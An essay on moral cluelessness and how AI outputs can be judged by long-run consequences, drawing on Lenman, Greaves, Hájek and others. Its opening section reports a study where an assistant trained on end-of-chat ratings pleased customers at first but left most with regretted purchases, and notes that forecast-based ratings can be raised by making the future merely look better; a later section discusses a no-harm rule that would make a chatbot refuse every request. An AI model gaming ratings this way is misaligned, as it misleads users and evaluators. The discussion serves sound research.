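# Cluelessness about long-run consequences and the evaluation of AI outputs by their outcomes

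## Judging an AI output by what it brings about

In moral philosophy, a person is clueless when they must choose between two acts and cannot tell which will have better consequences in the long run. Philosophers have debated this problem in earnest since 2000, when James Lenman argued that most consequences of any act are unknowable. He was criticizing consequentialism, the family of theories on which an act's moral quality depends only on its consequences. The problem also affects other moral theories, because any plausible theory gives consequences some weight in both making and evaluating decisions, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in her lecture slides.

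Anyone who judges an AI system's output faces the same predicament. Advice, code and arguments all have effects, many of them long after the output. An evaluator can respond in two ways. In approval-time evaluation, a reviewer accepts or rejects the output when the system produces it, before anyone knows its effects. In outcome-based evaluation, somebody judges the output by what happens because of it. Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot which television to buy. A reviewer who finds the reply clear and knowledgeable and clicks a thumbs-up has evaluated it at approval time. A friend who asks three weeks later whether the television does what the shopper needed, and judges the reply accordingly, has evaluated it by its outcome.

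The two verdicts can differ greatly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, fine-tuned copies of a small language model to act as a shop assistant. One copy learned from ratings given at the end of the chat, as is usual in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the replies raters prefer. The other learned from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase. A larger language model played the rater in both cases. Then 200 people each shopped with one of the assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about features that the shop's list kept hidden. They decided whether to buy, rated the service from 1 to 5, and rated it again after the buyers had learned whether their purchase met the requirement.

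Customers gave the assistant trained on end-of-chat ratings 3.74 at first and 2.65 afterwards. Its regret rate, the share of buyers who chose to return the item, was 0.64. The other assistant scored 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 0.23. A company that had only the first ratings would have picked the worse assistant, based on a difference of 0.05. The result is so clear partly because the outcome was a single fact that the experimenters already knew and could reveal immediately.

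Approval-time evaluation can take long-run consequences into account. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters had to imagine that a person followed each piece of advice for the next few months, then rank the replies by long-run benefit. This is still approval-time evaluation, because the raters only imagined the outcomes and nobody checked what happened. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents on similar forecasts and forbids the overseer to use actual outcomes. According to Liang and colleagues, the weakness of a forecast is that it depends on the reader's beliefs after reading the output, which has just changed those beliefs. A system can therefore raise its rating by making the future look better without improving it.

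### Three illustrations and the horizon

Three invented cases serve as examples. A chatbot advises a user to leave her job. A coding agent writes a patch that makes a widely used software library read dates faster. A conversation with an AI system leads a voter to support a local tax to pay for a railway.

| | After a minute | After a month | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job** | The user feels relieved and rates the reply highly | She has resigned, has spent part of her savings and has two interviews | Her income, city and friends differ from those she would have had, and so does the career of whoever took her old post |
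| **Patch** | The tests pass and the maintainer accepts the patch | Thousands of programs include it; most run faster, and one user reports an odd error | Other code relies on its quirks, or an intruder has found a flaw in it, or someone has rewritten the library and the patch is gone |
| **Voter** | Her answer on a survey scale moves | She has voted and has repeated the argument to her brother, or she has slid back to her old opinion | The town has a railway or it does not, and people have settled and built accordingly |

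Every consequence in the table is a difference from what would happen with some alternative output. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* likewise explains an act's consequences as what happens if one does it rather than the alternatives.

An evaluator can check the first column from the conversation alone, but the second requires a later follow-up. Nobody will follow up on most of the third, and anyone who did would find it hard to say which parts the output had caused. In the job case, the advice can also change the values by which the user later judges it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that a system may usefully estimate someone's employability or chance of success, but that the estimate cannot settle what it will mean to become the person who lives that future. If the user moves city and changes profession,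 in ten years she will judge the advice by tastes and loyalties that those changes gave her. Ji's own example is a student who picks computer science because AI seems to make the training valuable, while the same technology reorganises the entry-level jobs the student was aiming for.

The horizon of an evaluation is how far into the future the evaluator counts effects. Liang and colleagues build one into their definition of what a user gets out of a conversation. The conversation ends at step *k*, the user then acts, and the user's utility is

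U = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = k to t = k + N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is what the user does, and r is how good that is by the user's own preferences. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight when it is below 1. The definition requires the horizon N to be long enough for the user to experience the outcomes. That requirement is reasonable for a television, but nobody can name an N that is long enough for the patch, and any choice of N may leave out an effect large enough to reverse the verdict.

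Consequentialists disagree about how long effects count. As *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes, their positions range from immediate outcomes only to all eternity. One could also draw the line by causation instead of by date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism describes a view on which only an act's proximate effects are its consequences. Suppose someone gives a friend a set of steak knives, the pattern on the handles unforeseeably reminds her of something her husband did, and she stabs him. On this view, the death is not a consequence of the gift, because her voluntary act intervenes. The entry presents the idea as worth considering but apparently undeveloped. Advice, code and arguments from an AI have most of their effects through voluntary acts, such as a user resigning, a maintainer accepting a patch or a voter voting. A rule that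 stopped at the next voluntary act would therefore leave little in the table beyond its first column.

### Defining, measuring and guiding

People use consequences to define what an acceptable AI output is, to measure outputs for grading or training, and to guide the system's own choice. Ignorance of the future undermines each use differently.

Outcomes can be used to define a good output. A maintainer may hold that the patch was good if and only if the world goes better with it than without it, and may leave open whether anybody will ever find out. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is a criterion of rightness as opposed to a decision procedure. Consequences can settle which outputs are good even if no one works them out, just as the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight whether or not the golfer calculates anything. Not knowing the consequences doesn't refute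 the definition, but it means the maintainer knows what a good patch would be and can't tell whether this is one. Critics complain that a standard nobody consults has lost its force. Consequentialists reply that it still helps people choose between procedures. For example, total return is what makes an investment good, even if the best way to get it is to buy an index fund and stop thinking about returns.

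Measurement is different because a person grading outputs can wait, so not knowing the effects in advance does no harm if they later come to light. But an effect can enter a grade only if someone observes it and traces it to the output. Much current practice does not observe these effects. According to *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for their users' well-being, single-session tests give a strong signal about immediate perceived quality but a weak one about regret, entrenched beliefs and gradual over-reliance. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that prompt-and-response tests do not capture how outputs alter real outcomes over time.

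Waiting also doesn't help trace results to their causes. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that when results come late, or several interventions shape them together, nobody can credit or blame the model alone. A bad result may reflect missing data, or people who carried out a recommendation late or only in part. The user's two interviews after a month are partly due to the chatbot, partly to her CV and partly to the season. For such reasons, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers take baselines, repeat their assessments and distinguish association from causation. It cites a report that found no significant effect of the conditions researchers assigned people to, although heavier voluntary use was associated with worse outcomes. An evaluator who had seen only the heavy users would have drawn a causal conclusion that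 the results from the assigned conditions did not support.

A system that uses consequences to guide its own choices cannot wait to see them. The coding agent has to propose a patch now, so anything learned in 2036 comes too late for that decision. Any agent, artificial or biological, that tries to follow consequentialism in practice must therefore be able to predict consequences, as *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* observes. It need not make a new prediction for every case. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution, a written set of principles for a model to follow, for a consequentialist AI agent. Its first article makes rightness depend solely on consequences, but later text lets the agent use rules of thumb and social norms where these are reliable, and consider only proximate consequences when remote effects dilute its responsibility.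 This is a sensible concession, but to call a rule of thumb reliable is to claim that it brings good results. Someone has to have checked that claim by measuring outcomes, which involves the same difficulties of observing and tracing them.

### Good advice and bad luck

An evaluator who knew every consequence would still have to choose between two criteria. On the actual-value criterion, the better of two outputs is the one whose consequences turn out better. On the expected-value criterion, it is the one whose possible consequences are better on average, weighted by how probable each was when the system produced the output.

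The actual-value and expected-value criteria can disagree when the outcome depends on luck. Suppose a patient, Bob, asks a chatbot which of two medical procedures to choose. Option A causes ten minutes of pain for certain. Option B causes no pain with probability 0.9 and twenty minutes of pain with probability 0.1, so its expected pain is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes. (The numbers come from Reducing Suffering's *instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism*, an essay in which Bob decides without a chatbot.) The chatbot recommends B, and Bob has twenty minutes of pain. By the actual-value criterion, A would have been the better recommendation, because Bob would have had ten fewer minutes of pain. By the expected-value criterion, B was still the better recommendation, because its expected pain was 2 minutes and A's was 10.

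The essay favours expected value because people evaluate decisions in order to influence later ones. This applies with some force to training. If a developer penalised the chatbot for every patient who had a bad time with B, and it switched to A as a result, a hundred patients would suffer 1,000 minutes of pain instead of about 200. Some utilitarians still judge by actual value. They accept that a choice like Bob's was wrong but add that nobody is to blame for it. A compromise in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives "right" two senses. A doctor who prescribes the pill any responsible doctor would choose, but harms a patient who has an unknown virus, has acted wrongly in the objective sense but rightly in the moral one.

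Judging an output by its expected value requires deciding whose probabilities count. If the coding agent overlooks a flaw that an ordinary test would have exposed, it did not foresee the harm but could have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a father who feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he was not paying attention. He did wrong if foreseeable consequences matter, but not if only foreseen ones do. For AI outputs, an effect is foreseeable when someone can predict it with some confidence or knows that an act changes its probability. A higher risk of intrusion from a carelessly written patch is therefore foreseeable, even though no one can predict who the intruder will be.

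Whether an evaluator can use actual or expected value depends on the task. A definition can use either. A system choosing its next output can use only expected value, because the actual outcomes don't exist yet. Someone measuring outcomes afterward has a record of what happened, but not of what was likely to happen. With hundreds of patients like Bob, the average recorded outcome comes close to the expected value, so the two criteria give nearly the same advice about what to recommend. The patch and the railway vote each happen only once, so there are no repeated outcomes to average.

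Expected value therefore accounts for luck, provided that someone has the probabilities. A clinic can get Bob's one-in-ten probability from its records. No records give the probability that a small change to how a library reads dates will have done more harm than good after ten years. This is typical, because according to Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016), the majority of any action's consequences are unpredictable at the time of decision. If most effects arrive late and unseen, it is unclear what a judgment by outcomes can be based on.

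## The argument that most consequences of an act are unknowable

Lenman (2000) illustrates his argument with a story. Around 100 BC, in what is now southern Germany, a bandit named Richard destroys a village and finds one survivor, a pregnant woman named Angie. On a whim, he lets her live, which seems to be the one decent thing he does that day. But suppose Angie is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If Richard had killed her, Hitler would never have existed, so Richard's mercy is one of the causes of the Holocaust.

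It does not follow that Richard should have killed her. Lenman adds that her death might have led, through another line of descent, to a tyrant whose crimes were worse than Hitler's. Richard could not have known any of this. Even a historian with Angie's complete family tree could not compare the two outcomes, because the tree shows only what followed from sparing her.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out the argument in nine steps. In substance, they are:

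1. An identity-affecting act, meaning one that changes which people later exist, normally has vast and untraceable effects. So does an act that leads to one.
2. Many of the most serious acts are plainly identity-affecting, and a great many trivial acts lead to identity-affecting ones.
3. So for all these acts, the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the actual ones.
4. Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
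5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether their serious acts are right.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust was identity-affecting on an enormous scale.
7. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
8. But people can easily tell that he did.
9. So consequentialism is false.

Hitler is the agent in this example, whereas in the story of Richard he is a distant effect. The argument needs both the causal claim that small acts have enormous effects and the moral claim that a true theory would not leave Hitler's guilt in doubt.

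### How a few seconds change which child a couple has

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping on the way home from work to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them get everywhere at a different time than they otherwise would have. This speeds up or slows down many other people's journeys by a few seconds. Those people run into different acquaintances and get home at slightly different times, and some of them will conceive a child that day.

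If a couple has sex a few seconds later, a different sperm will almost certainly fertilise the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, put the number of sperm in a typical ejaculation at 200 million and think that a few milliseconds are likely to make the difference. The baby will then have different genes, and will grow up to do different things and have different children. Everything this person does, and the absence of everything the other child would have done, is an effect of helping the old lady. This person will also delay and hurry strangers, so the change spreads beyond one family. Greaves expects the number of altered identities to rise with each generation.

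MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that, if the average person produces one child, an act has probably altered a conception once it has altered the timing of 700,000 days in people's lives. This figure looks cautious, because a life of 70 years has about 25,600 days, so 700,000 days should contain about 27 conceptions. Even so, they claim only that every drive to the supermarket carries a significant risk of changing who later exists, not that every drive does so.

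Some of the later effects are deaths caused or prevented. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures showing that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime and that three in every thousand accidents are fatal. By those figures, about one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. A drive that eventually replaces a few hundred future motorists with different ones will therefore cause a few fatal crashes and prevent a few others, and the driver will never learn of any of them.

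The timing of an AI system's output can start the same process. A user who gets her answer in two seconds instead of five closes her laptop earlier and reaches the crossing before the lights change. If a developer makes a chatbot one second slower for a million users on one day, those users will conceive about 39 children that day, at one conception per 25,600 days of life, and some of those conceptions will come after the delay. An output's content also has effects. Advice to leave a job may send the user to another city, where she meets another partner. The faster patch shifts the timing of many people's work at once, and the railway changes when a whole town travels and who sits next to whom.

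The argument would change little even if a child from a different sperm were the same person with different genes. Greaves notes that one could make the same points without mentioning identity, since a child with different genes will do different things.

A more serious objection, which MIT OpenCourseWare lists, is that small acts may change who lives without changing large events. Perhaps the Holocaust would have happened without Hitler, because the conditions that brought him to power would have brought someone similar. MacAskill and Mogensen make a related point against arguments from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny initial differences grow large. Such systems can be disorderly in detail but orderly on a large scale, and so can resist small disturbances better than simpler systems do. MacAskill and Mogensen's own argument relies on reproduction, not chaos. On the separate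 question of whether the differences fade or cancel out, Greaves argues that they do neither.

### Nobody can tell which of two outputs turns out better

If Greaves is right, the actual-value criterion cannot help anyone choose or grade acts. To judge that the patch did more good than leaving the library alone, a maintainer must assume that the effects she cannot see would not reverse her verdict from the effects she can see. Greaves argues that this assumption is true only about half the time, and concludes that nobody is ever justified in being much more than 50% confident that one of two acts has the better consequences.

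A visible advantage helps little in judging which of two outputs is better if their unseen consequences could differ by much more. Suppose one output has a visible advantage d over another, and the unseen difference between them follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The probability that the output that looks better is better overall is then Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the visible advantage is one life saved and σ is a thousand lives, the probability is Φ(0.001), or about 0.5004. The normal distribution is assumed for illustration, but any symmetrical distribution centred on zero that is wide compared with d gives a similar result.

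An evaluator can therefore say only that the procedure Bob did not have would have been better for him that day, because it would have caused him less pain. The choice of procedure also changed when the surgeon finished, when the next patient went in and when Bob's taxi joined the traffic. Nobody knows whether the other procedure would still have been better by the actual-value criterion over a longer period.

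Many consequentialists respond by judging acts by their expected value rather than their actual consequences. Lenman thinks this only postpones the problem. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he argues that the only reason to decide by expected value would be that doing so in fact produces the best results, and people are clueless about what does. One reply is that expected value may itself be what makes an act right, so it needs no such support. Another is that ignorance of most effects does not weaken the reasons people do have, so saving a life matters as much when a million unknown lives are also at stake as when none are. Lenman also objects that the calculation relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities with equal evidence behind them.

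### Whether a theory can be true if nobody can apply it

A consequentialist can also keep the actual-value criterion and accept that we are ignorant of most consequences. Joe Slater (*The Journal of Ethics*, 2026) considers this response and the further claim that such ignorance does not count against the theory's truth. Suppose a doctor has two unlabelled vials, one that will cure her patient and one that will kill him. She has no idea which to use, and no moral theory can tell her, but it would be odd to conclude that her choice does not matter.

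This answers the complaint that consequentialism gives no guidance, but it does not answer the step about Hitler. People are more certain that the Holocaust was wrong than they are of any moral theory. A consequentialist who accepts widespread ignorance has to say that people do not know whether the Holocaust made history as a whole worse, and then explain their certainty in another way. The obvious explanation is that Hitler intended and foresaw the murder of millions and had no evidence that would justify expecting a compensating good. But that explanation judges him by foreseeable consequences, so a consequentialist who gives it has returned to something like expected value.

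Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, defends consequentialism by comparing it to metaphysical realism, the view that the world exists independently of what anyone thinks about it. Sceptics argue that if realism is true, nobody can know what the world is like, since all our experience might be an illusion. Few people reject realism for this reason. Dorsey argues that the argument from cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles realists, and that anyone who rejects consequentialism because of cluelessness is therefore in an awkward position.

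The comparison with scepticism supports the claim that a theory can be true even if we cannot apply it, but it is less help to someone who has to judge an output. People who reject scepticism believe they do know about tables and chairs, and only have to explain where the sceptic went wrong. Nobody believes they know what a chatbot's advice will have done after a thousand years. The sceptic also raises only the possibility of error, whereas Greaves and Lenman describe an ordinary biological process that gives us reason to expect large unseen effects.

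Slater's other response concerns "closed scenarios", cases described so that effects cannot spread. In one such case, two people are the last alive, they and everything around them will be destroyed in an hour, and one has a painkiller the other needs. The consequences of handing it over end within the hour, so a consequentialist can say what is right. If such cases are possible, the ignorance comes from how causes spread in our world and not from consequentialism itself. Slater does not expect many people to find either response satisfying, but thinks their dissatisfaction may reveal what they demand of a moral theory.

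Real AI outputs are never closed in this way. The nearest case is the output of a coding agent in a sealed test environment that its developers erase afterwards. Even there, the developers use the agent's score to decide what to train or release next, so its output affects the world through their decisions.

### Whether there is a fact about what would have happened

All these responses assume that one of the two acts would in fact have turned out better. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, denies that there is usually any such fact. Only the act a person performs has consequences, so comparing it with an alternative requires saying what would have happened if the person had chosen the alternative.

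Suppose first that the world contains chance events, and that a man helped an old lady across the road instead of going to the pub. If he had gone to the pub, somebody might then have tossed a coin. Hájek says it is false that the coin would have landed heads, because it might have landed tails. For the same reason, it is false that it would have landed tails. Which sperm reaches an egg is plausibly also a matter of chance. If so, there is no fact about which child would have been conceived next if the man had gone to the pub, and still less about who that child's descendants would have been.

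Suppose instead that the laws of nature and the exact state of the world at one moment determine everything that follows. "Going to the pub" still does not describe an exact state, because he could arrive a millisecond earlier or later, and that might change which children are born. Describing the act more exactly creates another problem, which Hájek calls clumsiness. Nobody can choose to arrive at the seventeenth millisecond instead of the eighteenth, so the exact arrivals are not options. A program can release its reply at a chosen millisecond, so it is less clumsy than a person. But the act is only a tiny part of the world, so even an exactly specified act does not determine what happens next.

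Hájek objects to the natural answer that we should imagine the actual world with only the act changed. Under determinism, he says, the act could have been different only if something had broken a law of nature or the universe had begun differently. Either change could have happened in several ways, each with a different later history. Some philosophers, whom he calls counterfactists, accept that there is a fact about how the untossed coin would have landed, though nobody can discover it. If they are right, the only difficulty is that we cannot know such facts. Lenman raised Hájek's doubt in only one sentence, suggesting that such talk might be "metaphysical nonsense on stilts".

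For someone grading an output, it makes no difference whether the truth about which act was better is unknown or doesn't exist, because the grader can't use it either way. The difference does matter to consequentialists who say that their theory is true although nobody can apply it. If Hájek is right, people aren't ignorant of which act was better in most cases, because there is no truth about it to know.

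Hájek also gives a case in which chance matters more than what would have happened. A psychopath considers connecting a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. The act is monstrous because it gives billions of people a one-half chance of dying, even though it is not true that they would die if he did it, since the coin might land tails. Hájek considers three ways to defend judging acts by their consequences. One uses objective probabilities, another uses probabilities based on the agent's evidence, and the third counts only short-term consequences that one can describe in general terms.

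### A rule against causing harm

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that people would face a worse problem if they stopped judging by consequences and followed rules instead, such as a rule against harming others. Their paralysis argument concludes that people who accept the usual rules should do as little as possible. They offer it as a *reductio*, an attempt to discredit an assumption by showing that it leads to an absurd result.

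The usual moral rules contain two asymmetries. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. According to the harm–benefit asymmetry, the reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. Philippa Foot's example shows why both are necessary. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the tide and can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think he must stop. The doctrine of doing and allowing explains why killing one is worse than letting five die, but the driver would also be actively helping the five, and the harm–benefit asymmetry explains why that doesn't justify the killing.

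Suppose that doing a certain harm counts as −2, allowing it as −1, and either causing or allowing an equal benefit as +1. (The numbers are invented, and only their order matters.) An unforeseeable effect is as likely to be a harm as a benefit. If driving to the supermarket causes the effect, its expected weight is ½ × (−2) + ½ × 1 = −½. If one stays at home and merely allows it, its expected weight is ½ × (−1) + ½ × 1 = 0. A thousand such effects count 500 against the drive, which outweighs any benefit of buying milk. The argument also applies to saving a child's life, because everything the child and her descendants do is an effect of the rescue.

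MacAskill and Mogensen support this with an imaginary pair of enchanted dice. Rolling them earns the player a dollar and either saves a stranger's life or kills someone, with about equal probability. On the usual rules it is wrong to roll, and they say that driving to the supermarket is much the same. The comparison is weaker because a player who leaves the dice alone ensures that the dice kill nobody, whereas someone who stays at home can expect as many unforeseeable deaths to follow as someone who drives. Driving is judged worse than staying at home only because the deaths that follow it count as things the driver did.

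The argument applies to AI if a developer adopts a rule that no output may cause harm. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that such a rule would permit an AI system to do anything at all, since every action influences many later events, some of which will involve harm. Refusing to answer does not avoid the problem. If a chatbot refuses to advise a user about her job, she closes the window sooner, asks her brother instead and perhaps stays in the job. Her life then goes differently than it would have, and so do other people's lives.

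If a refusal merely allows harm, the developer's rule requires the chatbot to refuse every request, even one for help choosing a television. If a refusal also does harm, the rule forbids refusing as well as answering.

Philosophers have no settled test for whether staying still does harm or only allows it. In one case that MacAskill and Mogensen discuss, an earthquake throws a man on top of a stranger, who will suffocate unless he moves. If he stays still, he seems to kill her. In another, Henry daydreams in a sealed room while dust settles and closes a circuit that sets off a bomb, and he seems only to allow the resulting death. On Jonathan Bennett's analysis, staying still makes something happen if most of the ways the person could have moved instead would not have led to it. An AI's refusal might then count as doing harm, since most other replies would have led to a different future. MacAskill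 and Mogensen answer that a whole future can depend on one particular act even though no single event in it does. They say they don't know exactly what makes the earthquake case special, but presume that inactivity normally counts as allowing.

There are several ways to resist the argument, and each suggests a different harm rule for AI.

**Counting only foreseeable harm.** Lenman holds that people should ordinarily not be morally concerned with effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that nobody can draw the line in the right place. Suppose that harms below a certain probability do not count, and that pressing a button has slightly less than that probability of killing one person. If the person pressing it learns that it would kill a million people with the same probability, she clearly has to reconsider, so the line must depend on how bad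 the harm is as well as how likely it is. This defeats a fixed threshold, but not a rule about known risks, because she knows that the button creates the risk. Nobody knows of any death that a chatbot makes more likely by replying promptly rather than slowly.

One reply is to count only harm that is close enough in the causal chain. One version exempts harm that comes about through another person's voluntary act. MacAskill and Mogensen object that an arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator is an active party to the murders, although the dictator's men do the killing. The exemption would also excuse a chatbot that helped someone plan a poisoning. A remark in *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* draws a narrower distinction, that people might blame the arms dealer but do not blame every supply chain that made some murder possible. On this view, a pupil's marriage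 caused the birth of the pupil's child, but the pupil's schoolteacher did not, even if the child would not exist without her. This version still assigns blame for the poisoning, but not for the delay at the traffic lights.

One proposal is to permit acts that make nobody worse off in expectation. A drive to the supermarket raises no particular person's overall prospect of harm, so nobody could reasonably object to it beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this saves more people inside. Every resident might be safer with the ambulance than without it, yet the two philosophers think it would be wrong for the town to use it. The example shows that benefiting everyone equally in advance does not justify every killing. But it differs from the supermarket drive because the town knows exactly how its ambulance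 would kill, and the driver has no such knowledge about the trip.

One response is to deny that the victims are worse off. Some of them would never have existed without the act, so on a common account of harm it has not harmed them. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many defenders of rules against doing harm reject this account. They add that if a driver exists only because of the act, the people that driver injures would mostly have existed anyway. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before an act affects only people who owe their existence to it.

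MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another solution: aiming to improve the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. Such an act has expected long-run benefits to weigh against the harms. But this rule permits little else. A chatbot following it could help a researcher prevent pandemics but could not recommend a television, unless doing so also benefited the distant future.

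D'Alessandro avoids such results by defining a safe AI system as one that does not *unduly* harm or endanger people. The definition allows a system to cause minor inconvenience, or to choose the least bad of several harmful options. He leaves engineers, regulators and ethicists to decide what counts as undue, and concentrates on extreme harms such as human extinction. A developer who uses such a rule can compare the foreseeable harms of answering with those of refusing. For example, if a user asks how to stop a wound bleeding, the main foreseeable harm comes from refusing.

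## Whether long-run effects fade, cancel out or persist

An evaluator could ignore the unseen effects of an output if they made little difference overall. Philosophers call this "washing out", a phrase they use for several different claims. Effects might fade with time. They might stay large but cancel one another out. Chance might scramble them, so that the far future is about as likely to go well whatever anyone did. A later event might undo them, as when someone rewrites a software library and an earlier patch disappears. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, uses the phrase for a claim about knowledge, that predictions get worse the further ahead they are made for. Webb models an altruist who receives a noisy signal of how much good each of two projects will do. The noise increases with distance in time, and if it increases fast enough, the altruist should choose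 between the projects by their near-term effects.

### Ripples on a pond

In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore suggests that effects fade. He observes that nobody plans by forecasts of more than a few centuries, and that people generally think they have acted rationally if they secure a balance of good within days, months or years. That belief is reasonable only if later effects are unlikely to reverse the balance. Moore proposes that they are unlikely to do so because, as time passes, events depend less on any one act and more on circumstances that would have been the same anyway. An act first makes a marked change in a small area, and later only very small changes over a wide one. Most things of great value or disvalue are marked changes, so the later differences should matter little.

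Moore qualifies this suggestion with "perhaps". He thinks someone might prove it by studying how effects become neutralised, but admits that without a proof nobody has grounds for calling one act even probably right and another wrong. Seventy years later the philosopher J. J. C. Smart was more confident, comparing remote consequences to the furthest ripples a dropped stone makes on a pond.

Many visible effects do fade like this. If the faster patch saves a clerk ten seconds, nobody could find any trace of them in her life a year later. But Greaves replies in *Cluelessness* that small delays also change which children people conceive. A ripple weakens as it spreads, whereas a child who would not otherwise have existed goes on to cause new effects. Greaves argues that many of the differences between this child's actions and those of the child they would otherwise have had matter more than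 helping an old lady across the road.

Even if an output's unseen effects fade over time, they can outweigh its visible benefit if they fade too slowly. Suppose an output has a visible benefit of 1, followed by a series of unseen effects that are each independently as likely to be bad as good. If their sizes are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, they can never add up to more than 1, so they can't make the output harmful overall. If the sizes start at 0.8 and each is four-fifths of the one before, they make the output harmful overall about one time in four.

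### Why random effects do not cancel out

Greaves uses the theory of random walks to reject what she calls the cancellation postulate, the idea that the unseen effects stay large but the good and bad ones balance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin n times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails. Their average distance from the starting point is about √(2n/π), or 0.8√n, so it grows with the number of tosses.

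Each step now represents an unseen effect of an output, with size 1 and random sign. The table shows how often an evaluator who judged only by a visible benefit would be right about the total.

| Number of unseen effects | Typical size of their total | Visible benefit of 1 gives the right verdict | Visible benefit of 10 gives the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 54% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 50.4% | 54% |
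| 1,000,000 | 800 | 50.04% | 50.4% |

If an output has 10,000 long-run effects of size 1, each equally likely to be good or bad, they cancel except for an average remainder of about 80, or 0.8% of the total. Whether the output was good overall depends on the sum of its effects, and a remainder of 80 is much larger than a visible benefit of 1. People who expect random effects to cancel are probably thinking of the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses, which approaches one half as the tosses continue.

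Greaves notes that the economist Tyler Cowen accepts the cancellation reply, at least for big acts. The calculation gives him some support, since with 10,000 unseen effects a visible benefit of 165 would give the right verdict 95% of the time. With a million effects, the benefit would have to be 1,645 to be as reliable. The benefit needed therefore grows with the number of later effects, and Greaves expects that number to keep rising.

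The calculation makes simplifications that mostly favour cancellation. It gives every effect the same size, but real histories include a few enormous ones. If one of the 10,000 effects had size 1,000, the typical total would be about 1,000 instead of 80. It also assumes that the signs are independent. With a slight positive correlation of 0.01 between every pair of effects, the typical total would be roughly ten times larger. Links between effects can also help cancellation. When the user who left her job gets a new one, another applicant doesn't, and his loss offsets some of her gain. The effects on their great-grandchildren, however, aren't linked in this way.

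### Whether chance scrambles the difference

Greaves assumes determinism and thinks relaxing the assumption would not matter in the end. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, argues that if the world contains genuine chance, the differences that ordinary acts make soon dissipate. Genuine chance means that the past and the laws of nature leave more than one outcome possible. An act then leaves open a huge number of possible futures, and what matters is how it changes their probabilities.

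Shiller illustrates the idea with a pack of cards. Putting the three of diamonds on top before a fair shuffle doesn't change any card's chance of ending up on top. Perhaps the generations between Richard the bandit and the twentieth century worked like a shuffle. Hitler himself could not have been born without Angie, but someone much like him might have been about as likely to be born either way.

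To measure how big a difference an act makes, Shiller divides the possible futures into groups, such as those with a genocide in the next century and those without. He adds up the sizes of the changes in the groups' probabilities and halves the sum. On this measure, buying one brand of cereal would have a massive effect if it changed the probability of genocide by 0.02, but not if it changed it by only 10⁻²⁰.

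The argument has four main steps:

1. A large random sample usually resembles the population it comes from.
2. The futures that an ordinary act leaves open are like a random sample of the futures that were open before it.
3. If chance events are common, every act leaves open an enormous number of futures.
4. So the futures left open by an act and by its alternative contain nearly the same mix of good and bad, and the choice between them hardly changes the probability of anything important.

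The claim about random samples is standard statistics. The argument depends mostly on the claim that an ordinary act picks out something like a random sample. Shiller defends this claim by arguing that acts affect the distant future only in combination with many other events, just as a die in a shaken cup lands according to how it strikes the other dice. Each of those events can influence history as strongly as the original act did. Any bias would also have to hold up across very different histories. Sparing Angie would make a modern dictator more likely only if it did so on average over histories in which Christianity flourished in Europe and histories in which Manichaeism, a rival religion, overtook it.

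Shiller also gives a numerical example. One coin lands heads 98% of the time, and another lands tails 98% of the time. Someone makes a hundred tosses, starting with one coin and switching coins whenever a toss goes against the current coin's bias. The last toss matches the first coin's bias a little under 51% of the time. By Shiller's own measure, the choice of first coin changes the final toss's probability of heads by about 0.017. He gives a figure below 0.01, but the error doesn't affect his point, because the difference falls to about 0.0003 after another hundred tosses.

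Shiller estimates that the lives of a quintillion people could add up to about 10³¹ different amounts of welfare. A pack of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so if each order led to a different future, there would be about 10³⁶ futures for every amount of welfare. His assumptions are rough, but better ones would be unlikely to close such a wide gap.

The argument depends on chance being real, which Shiller says is still unclear. If chance isn't real, then moving the three of diamonds does change which card comes out on top, though nobody can say which card that will be, and Greaves's picture is right.

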